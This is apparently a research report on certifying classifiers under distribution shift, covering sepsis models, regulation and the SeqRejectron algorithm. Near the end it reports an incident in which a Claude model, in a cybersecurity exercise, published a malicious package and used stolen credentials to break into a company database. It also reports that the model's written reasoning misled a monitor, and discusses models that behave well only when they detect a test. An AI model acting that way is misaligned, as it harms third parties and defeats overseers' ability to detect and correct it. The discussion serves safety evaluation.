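### How often the labelling rule changes

WhyShift contains the best evidence on whether the covariate-shift assumption holds for tabular data. It splits each loss of accuracy into two parts with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023):

1. Reweight both populations to resemble a shared one, made up of the kinds of people who are common in both.
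2. Calculate the model's accuracy on this shared population, once with the training population's labels and once with the target's.
3. Attribute the difference between the two results to a changed labelling rule, and the rest of the loss to changed inputs.

In 87% of the 169 comparisons where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed labelling rule accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%.) It accounted for 89% of the fall for an income model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico, and all of the fall for a taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá. Changed inputs dominated in only two of the shifts in WhyShift, one between 2010 and 2017 in a census task and one between younger and older Californians, which the researchers constructed for this purpose.

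The labelling rule often changes between places because the data leave out a relevant feature. When the researchers gave the California model each person's ability to speak English, its loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. People with the same recorded features had different incomes in the two places partly because those features didn't include English ability.

The 87% applies to comparisons with large losses, none of them clinical. The rule may change less often where the measurements capture nearly everything that matters, as pixels do for many images. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classified four of eight business-data tasks as mainly covariate shift and the other four as a mixture of both kinds of shift.

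Hospital data also give reason to expect a mixture. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports that 1.9% of patients died at one hospital in its data, compared with 5% to 10% at the others. Different inputs could explain part of such a gap, but *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer patients, lists causes that would change the rule itself, such as different standards of care or unrecorded differences in tumour genetics.

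This is a problem for certificates based on inputs, although they may detect a changed rule indirectly. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found that the size of the input shift helps predict the size of the unseen shift in the labelling rule. If that holds for hospitals, a learner that rejects B because of its inputs will sometimes also protect B from a changed rule, though no theorem guarantees this. Stage 3 should therefore include both kinds of shift, and researchers should report the results for each separately. Since the benchmarks contain target labels, researchers can classify each shift afterwards, for instance with the estimators in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*.

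### Raw measurements or a network's features

With hundreds of raw measurements, even degree 4 produces too many polynomial terms to be practical. One workaround is to freeze A's trained neural network, reduce its internal features to about ten numbers per patient, and run the learner on those. Ten features give only 1,001 terms up to degree 4. Rosenfeld and Garg did something similar when they trained linear critics on frozen features for DIS².

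The objection is that learned features aren't guaranteed to follow any particular distribution. Training pushes the features of the two classes apart, so they tend to form two clusters, which no log-concave population has. The features can also discard information. Suppose the network ignores low blood pressure because hardly any of A's patients had it. At B, patients with and without it then have the same features but different risks. The shift in the raw inputs has become a change in the labelling rule for the features, which the test can't detect.

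The choice of network can also change how different two hospitals look. *SMI* (2026) measured the shift between pairs of eICU hospitals using two ways of turning medical codes into features. The average shift was 74 with one and 51 with the other. The paper treats the lower number as better robustness, but it could equally mean that the second set of features leaves out an important difference between hospitals. Labels are needed to determine which explanation is right.

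Frozen features can still help. Zeng and colleagues described each person in a sentence, converted it into 4,096 numbers with a language model, and trained a small network on those numbers. This method came first in 85% of the comparisons with a clear winner on one census task and 45% on another. The study should run each learner on raw measurements and on frozen features from at least two networks. It should compute A's reference values from patients who were not in the network's training data. Any success with features would be an empirical finding about those networks, and the theorem would not cover it.

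### What to measure

No single outcome is enough, because a useless learner can score perfectly on any one of them.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | Useless learner with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Among accepted shifts, the share on which the error at B exceeds the stated bound | One that always rejects, or always states a bound of 100% |
| Rejection rate on harmless shifts | Among shifts that raise the error by at most 2 points, the share rejected | One that always accepts |
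| Abstention per subgroup | The share of each group without an answer, at A and at B | One that answers for everyone |
| Running time | Hours and memory at the size of the real data | One that rejects without looking |
| Labels saved | The number of random labels from B that would support the same bound | One that states a very low bound without evidence |

Measuring the violation rate requires a numerical bound. With noisy labels, the theorem's bound includes the unknown λ, so before anyone looks at hospital B's labels, researchers should record a value for λ that clinicians are willing to defend. If a violation occurs, fitting a single rule to both hospitals' labels will show whether λ was larger than assumed or the learner failed.

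Most harmless shifts will have to come from outside TableShift, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a significant change in accuracy. Only two of the 15, on income and unemployment, lost less than 2 points. The eight business-data tasks are candidates. At least half of the features in each differed significantly between training and target data, so a moment test would probably reject all eight, yet accuracy rose in six.

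The number of labels saved is the outcome most likely to disappoint, because a small labelled sample can support the same error bound. Suppose A's classifier errs on 8% of B's patients, and a learner certifies an error of at most 16%. If the classifier makes five mistakes on a random sample of 63 labelled patients from B, that sample supports the same bound at 95% confidence. For the 29% bound that noisy labels produced in an earlier example, one mistake on 15 patients is enough. Labels can also improve the model. In one of the census tasks, retraining on 32 labelled target records raised performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 comparisons where the labelling rule had changed most.

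The study also needs simple baselines. One is a learner that accepts at random, at the same rate as the real learner. Its violation rate will be close to the share of all shifts on which the bound fails, so comparing the two learners shows whether the real one chooses better than chance. Other baselines are a classifier that tries to tell the two hospitals apart, a vote among independently trained models, and DIS². The SeqRejectron results show how easily a simple vote can match a method derived from theory.

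### How many shifts the study needs

If a learner's certificates fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent accepted shifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. Seeing no failures in 59 accepted shifts therefore supports a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 accepted shifts without a failure.

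Only accepted shifts count, so if the learner accepts a third of the shifts it is given, the study needs about 177 shifts to obtain 59 acceptances. A learner that always rejects never violates its bound, but it also never adds to the count.

A good learner can easily fail a test that requires a perfect record. With a true failure rate of 1%, it has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 accepted shifts. Testing 181 accepted shifts and allowing up to four failures supports the same claim, that the failure rate is below 5%, and the same learner would pass about 96% of the time.

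The public benchmarks contain far fewer independent shifts than their size suggests. The 7,650 census comparisons involve only 51 regions, each of which is the target 50 times per dataset. If one region has an unusual economy, all 50 certificates for it may fail together. Only 25 pairs can be formed without using a region twice, and even if none of those 25 certificates failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. Using all three datasets adds little, because they come from the same census survey and cover the same regions. Splitting Camelyon17 into hundreds of samples doesn't help either, because they all come from five hospitals.

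eICU could supply enough shifts, at a price. Researchers could pool half of its hospitals as A and treat each of the other hundred or so as a separate B. The learner would have to accept 59 of them, and each would offer only about 1,000 admissions, half of what hospital B has. All the verdicts would also concern a single trained classifier. A failure rate below 1% is out of reach with this database.

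The available shifts are also not a representative sample of those a hospital will meet. The shifts in TableShift's tasks all change accuracy, and Ulichney and Coston picked three eICU hospitals because their patients looked unusual in age, race or ethnicity. Such choices make sense for testing whether a method detects problems, but a failure rate measured on them may not apply to an ordinary pair of hospitals. The eICU design is better in this respect if the researchers choose the hospitals at random.

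Finally, the researchers must fix every setting before they see the results: the degree, the thresholds, the assumed λ, the preprocessing and the definition of a harmless shift. A learner whose certificates fail 10% of the time has a 12% chance of no failures on 20 shifts. If someone tries ten independent settings with this failure rate, the chance that at least one has no failures is 73%. Researchers should follow the example of SeqRejectron's threshold rule, which uses training data alone, rather than the evaluation of D3M by Nguyen and colleagues, which chose settings by their detection rate on shifted data. If they must tune on real shifts, they should use data from hospitals that they exclude from the rest of the experiment.

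### Results that would count for and against use

Stage 1 could show with little effort that a learner is impractical. If it needs millions of records for 20 Gaussian measurements even with the thresholds as low as the optimiser allows, hospital B can't use it, and real data won't change that. The same holds if its error bound is no better than the error from predicting "no complication" for everyone.

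In Stage 2, a learner is safe to take further if it starts rejecting long before it starts accepting bad classifiers. A learner that accepts bad classifiers under mild label noise or nearly identical columns should not be used on patients, however well it does in other tests, because real records have both.

In Stage 3, the case for use would be strong if a learner had at most four violations in 181 accepted shifts, accepted at least half of the harmless shifts, and had clearly fewer violations than both random acceptance and the classifier that tells hospitals apart. It should also not leave one group of patients mostly without answers. If violations were common and nearly all came from changed labelling rules, the theorems would still hold, but the method would be unfit for hospitals that label differently. If a plain vote among models did equally well, B should use that instead.

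A learner that is nearly always right but seldom accepts would be of little use to hospital B, which could label 63 patients instead. It might still help a vendor with 500 client hospitals. If it accepted 100 of the hospitals with a bound of 16%, the vendor would avoid labeling about 6,300 of 31,500 patients.

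## How shifted deployments are assured at present

Hospitals already run predictive models on patients who were not in the developers' data. To assure these models, they rely on tests with labelled cases, regulators' reviews of those tests and any monitoring that follows. One well-documented failure involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The Epic sepsis model

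Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software. The model is a logistic regression, so it raises an alert when a weighted sum of measurements exceeds a threshold, as with a halfspace. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

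Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked this at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from official surveillance criteria or from diagnosis codes combined with clinical signs, and counted only the scores from before sepsis began. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

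| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had often recognised sepsis without it. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the numbers in the table but not the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

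New patients may not fully explain the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) studied the same hospital system and found that the model's AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from records of what doctors did once they suspected sepsis.

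In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on orders for antibiotics. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, and this training requires labels from hospital B.

A TDS learner would probably not have solved Michigan's problem. A test of the inputs might well have rejected Michigan's data, but it would have rejected almost any other hospital's too. Even if the test had accepted the data, the guarantee would have been hard to use, because the theorems bound the error rate, which counts a false alarm and a missed case equally. By that measure, a model that never raised an alert would have done better, with an error rate of 6.6% compared with the 20.4% in the table.

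### What regulators require

Epic's model reached these hospitals without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, so the rules below cover only some of the software hospitals use.

Most AI devices that need clearance take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer submits test results, which can come from old records. FDA guidance recommends test data that represent the intended patients, but no general rule sets a minimum number of hospitals that the data must come from.

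Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. The summaries reported only retrospective studies for 126 devices and no testing at more than one site for 93. Only 29 summaries reported testing at three or more sites. The FDA may have seen tests that the summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a device can't see them.

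A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA for any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. The changes can differ between hospitals, so a manufacturer could get permission to retrain its model at each hospital, provided every retrained version passes the agreed tests.

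After release, US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but they have no general duty to measure accuracy at each hospital. When software misses a case of sepsis, it may look like any other case that was hard to spot, so a fall in accuracy can easily go unreported. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

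The European Union's medical device regulation puts more weight on what happens after sale. An independent body must assess most diagnostic software before it is sold, and the manufacturer must have a plan for collecting clinical data throughout the product's life. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also update their safety reports every year. The EU's AI Act also requires data suited to the place where the system will operate, and allows changes that the manufacturer specified in advance. By late 2026, its high-risk obligations did not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Neither law requires a separate accuracy test at each hospital.

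### The argument for statistical monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace today's monitoring with formal statistical tests. They say that clinicians now check average performance manually and sporadically, often after harm has occurred. Their main figure comes from a 2024 review of public documents, which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may have plans that they did not publish.

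They propose a sequence of tests:

1. Test whether the inputs, the labels or the relation between them has changed.
2. If so, test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, or below a fixed minimum.
3. If it has, look for the groups of patients most affected, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model.

They also suggest testing whether the mistakes now affect different kinds of patient. They argue against models that keep learning from new data because regulators want reproducible versions and a model that changes every day is hard to audit.

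The first step saves fewer labels than it seems to. Hospital B can test for a change in the inputs without labels, but Dolin and colleagues' test for a change in the labelling rule needs labels. Once B has a random labelled sample, it can count the classifier's mistakes on it.

The second step puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a problem. Suppose B's limit is an error of 13%, the true error is 20%, and B labels 50 patients. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the test needs at least 12 mistakes to raise an alarm, and it misses the problem 71% of the time. With 185 labels, it would detect the problem about 80% of the time. B could instead require evidence that the error is below 13% before using the classifier. With 50 labels, the classifier could then make at most two mistakes, and one with a true error of 8% would pass only 23% of the time. A regulator that asks for "statistically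 valid" monitoring therefore also has to say whether it is worse to miss a classifier that exceeds the limit or to reject one that meets it, and how many labels the hospital must collect.

Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that, after release, labels are often late, expensive or missing. They list as an open problem that tests for covariate shift assume the labelling rule hasn't changed, which hospitals usually can't verify.

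### Where a certificate could enter

A certificate from a TDS learner applies to one pair of populations, so it is of little use at clearance, when the manufacturer doesn't yet have records from most of the hospitals that will buy the device. It would be more useful at installation, where a change control plan could require the manufacturer to run the test on each new hospital's recent records and to label a sample wherever the test rejects. Across 500 hospitals with δ = 5%, the test could accept up to 25 bad classifiers on average even if every assumption held, so the plan would need a much smaller δ.

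A PQ learner would be applied later, while the device is in use, because it determines for each patient whether the classifier should abstain. The regulator would then have to review the selector as part of the device, including how often it leaves particular groups of patients without an answer.

Either kind of learner could also help B decide when to collect labels. This use does not depend on λ, the joint error of the best single rule at both hospitals. If the learner rejects or abstains too readily, B collects some unnecessary labels and nobody is harmed. But B can already use a simple comparison of input distributions for the same purpose.

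A regulator seems less likely to accept a certificate in place of labels, although regulators do accept assumptions they cannot verify. When the FDA clears a device on data from three hospitals, it assumes the device will work similarly at the others. A manufacturer could defend a value of λ in a similar way. Suppose it has labels from A and from 20 other hospitals. For each of the 20, it looks for one rule that does well both there and at A. The sum of that rule's two error rates is an upper bound on λ for the pair, apart from sampling error. If all 20 sums are below 12%, and hospital B is like a random draw from the same pool, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that λ exceeds 12% at no more than 14% of hospitals.

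However, the manufacturer can use the same labels to measure the classifier's error at each of the 20 hospitals. If the error is below 12% at all of them, the manufacturer can make the same statement about the error directly, without λ or the assumption that A's inputs are Gaussian. The certificate would add only a check that B's inputs resemble A's. A regulator could reasonably accept the certificate as supporting evidence, but has little reason to accept it alone.

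### Evidence about general-purpose models

For general-purpose AI models, such as language models that carry out tasks on a computer, the important shift is from test conditions to real use. Developers can't test these models at each place they will be used. They evaluate the models before release and add safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that review what a model has done. Some also publish reports in which they argue that the remaining risk is low.

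One example is the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment across many settings is "very unlikely". The support for this claim includes experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones. The listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. In either case, evidence from one population could fail to carry over to another.

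Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument based on limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model.

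The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

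A TDS certificate can be wrong, but it is clear what would make it wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment benchmarks because they behave well or because training taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

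### What the cybersecurity incidents revealed

In 2026 a configuration mistake exposed several models to the shift from testing to real use. Anthropic's alignment assessment of that September covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the exercises were connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's main public package repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

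Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An audit can cover thousands of situations and still omit the kind in which misalignment appears, just as A's records may contain no dialysis patients.

The investigation also weakened a common source of evidence, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, altering the evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

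That written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts afterwards. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in this incident, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after such incidents, and they may do less well on unfamiliar cases.

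Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The behaviour is therefore repeatable and became less common, but its rate in real use can't be inferred from these figures. An automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise outside tests. If they arose once in 100,000 sessions, a 33% rate would mean about one harmful session in 300,000. If they arose once in 1,000, it would mean about one in 3,000. Importance weighting has the same limitation when the density ratio is unknown.

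The second reason is that in every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated some part of the setting as fake, and in the replication it was fake. The replication therefore can't distinguish a model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a simulation from one that also behaves badly when it mistakes the real internet for a simulation, which would be more worrying. Anthropic calls building evaluations that are representative of behaviour in deployment an open research problem.

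### Why the theorems do not cover these models

The theorems define error as disagreement between a prediction and a correct label. A language model that writes a program or carries out a ten-hour task has many acceptable outputs, so its error rate isn't defined until someone judges each one. The joint error also requires a class of rules containing at least one that judges correctly both in tests and in real use. Nobody has identified a simple class like that for acceptable behaviour.

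A monitor comes closer to fitting the theory because it is a classifier that labels transcripts as harmful or harmless. The Chow test works with any classifier and could in principle compare a monitor's behaviour on test and real transcripts. But transcripts are long texts, which do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and reducing them to a few features could discard what distinguishes real cases from test cases.

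A model's actions can also affect its later inputs. An agent that opens an email account will then receive email, whereas B's patients are the same whichever classifier B installs. So records of one agent's inputs are not a sample of the inputs a different model would receive in its place.

The worst case for any method is a model whose behaviour depends on signs of being tested. Suppose every test contains some trace of being a test and no real task does. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it finds the trace would then produce identical test results. This is the same problem as in the example of patients under and over 60, with tests in place of the younger patients. More tests of this kind cannot distinguish the two models, and neither can unlabelled records of real tasks, so a sound TDS learner would have to reject. Developers can make tests more realistic,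 so that they overlap with real tasks, or check what the model does in real use, which amounts to collecting target labels.

### SeqRejectron: learning when to stop

SeqRejectron, the imitation-learning algorithm from May 2026, deals with one of these problems, the effect of actions on later inputs. The recordings it uses include the expert's actions only in the training environment. One of Goel and colleagues' examples is a policy for treating sepsis that is trained in an intensive-care unit with full records and moved to one that does not record precise doses.

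The learner must return a policy and a rule for when to stop. Completeness requires that it stop in at most a share ε of training episodes. Soundness requires that, before stopping in the target environment, it cost at most ε more than the expert on average. The version for policies without randomness works as follows:

1. Find the policies that reproduce every recorded action of the expert. Choose one as the base policy.
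2. From the rest, choose a small set of validators. On nearly all the target recordings, whichever consistent policy is the expert's, some validator must disagree with the base policy no later than the expert's policy would.
3. Run the base policy, and stop the first time any validator would act differently.

The expert's own policy is among the consistent ones, so the learner will usually stop before it does something the expert would not. As long as its actions match the expert's, it meets the same situations the expert would, so recordings of the expert are enough even though the learned policy will affect its own inputs.

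Applying Rejectron separately at every step of an episode would be simpler, but the number of recordings its guarantee requires grows with the square of the episode's length, a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth by certifying the whole run up to the stopping point. The number of recordings it requires depends on the episode's length only through the largest possible cost of an episode and the size of the policy class.

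The exact bound uses a quantity Z. For a class of |Π| policies, a failure probability δ and an adjustable tolerance η,

Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · ln|Π| + ln(5/δ),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With m training recordings, the policy stops in at most a share Z/m of training episodes. With n target recordings, and ignoring a small computational term, its extra cost before stopping is at most

η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n

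as a share of the largest possible cost.

For a class of one million policies, with δ = 5% and η = 5%, the algorithm uses up to 280 validators, and Z is about 3,890. Guaranteeing a stopping rate of 5% takes about 78,000 training recordings, and limiting the extra cost to 10% takes about 520,000 target recordings. A million policies is a very small class. A neural network with 1,000 eight-bit weights would need about 31 million training recordings for the same stopping rate, whereas the experiments used 30 recordings.

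In general, the learner's stopping rate in the target environment has no useful bound. If the distributions of situations the expert meets in the two environments are close in total variation distance, the target stopping rate is at most the training bound plus that distance.

### Random actions and imperfect experts

Many policies, including language models, choose their actions partly at random. Two such policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these policies, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much they differ, at each step and stops when the total passes a threshold θ. If one policy turns left with probability 50% and the other with 60%, each step adds about 0.0051, so a threshold of 0.1 allows 19 such steps.

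The proof needs a much lower threshold. It bounds the total variation distance between the stopped runs of the learned policy and the expert by √(2θ) + 2η. Keeping this bound below 10% requires θ to be below 0.005, which a single step of that kind would exceed. The number of training recordings needed also grows faster as the guaranteed error shrinks. Halving the error can take 16 times as many recordings, and Goel and colleagues proved that any learner that must choose its policy from the class needs at least about eight times as many. They know of no efficient algorithm that keeps the guarantee in the random case.

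Another version covers experts whose policy is outside the class. Let Δ be the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this chance is higher. The stopping rate and the extra cost are on the order of √Δ, plus terms that shrink with more data. Long tasks therefore require a very close match at each step. Even if the best policy matches the expert with probability 99.9% at each of 100 steps, independently, it departs from the expert in 9.5% of episodes, which makes √Δ about 31%.

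### What else the experiments showed

Further tests in the simulated environments identify conditions under which stopping helps at all.

Adding up small differences between policies mattered in the game Space Invaders, where the policies were stochastic. With handovers in at most 5% of training episodes, the Hellinger rule closed 68% of the gap between the unaided policy and the expert, while a rule that used the same validators but compared only each policy's most likely action closed 4%.

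The method closed much less of the gap when the shift didn't lead the policy into unfamiliar situations. For the walking robot, it closed 11% to 14% of the gap when motor torque was reduced to 60% of normal instead of 40%, or when wind was added. It closed none of the gap after one shove at the start of an episode, because the later situations looked like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than letting the policy continue, because the expert could no longer recover.

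An agent built on a language model would raise further difficulties. Someone would have to record experts doing the same tasks in the target environment, and an expert would have to be ready to take over at any moment without any loss. If real tasks always differed visibly from tests, some policies would match the expert in every test but depart from the expert's behavior in real use. Validators chosen from these policies would stop the agent at the start of nearly every real task. Stopping would be the right response to the evidence, but the expert would then have to do the work.

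### Certificates and current practice compared

In the table, the middle column describes devices that regulators have cleared, so it does not cover the original Epic model.

| | TDS or PQ certificate | Cleared medical device | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | For one named target population, error below a stated bound; PQ learners may abstain on single cases | Acceptable safety and performance for an intended use, across hospitals | Low remaining risk, usually in words and across many uses |
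| Main assumptions | Training inputs have the assumed form, and λ is small | New hospitals resemble the tested ones, and local labelling and workflow do not change the result | Behaviour in tests carries over to real use, and the tests cover the situations that matter |
| Evidence | A proof, labelled training data and unlabelled target data | Labelled test cases, often old records and sometimes from one site | Evaluations, tests of safeguards, reviews of transcripts and outside assessments |
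| What outsiders can check | The proof, and some departures from the assumed inputs; λ only with target labels | Public summaries, plus the hospital's own labelled sample | What the developer publishes or shares with reviewers |
| Response to failure | On rejection, no classifier; on abstention, a person decides; no built-in way to notice a wrong acceptance | Incident reports, corrections or recalls, and updates under an agreed plan | New evaluations, monitors and restrictions, and changes to training |
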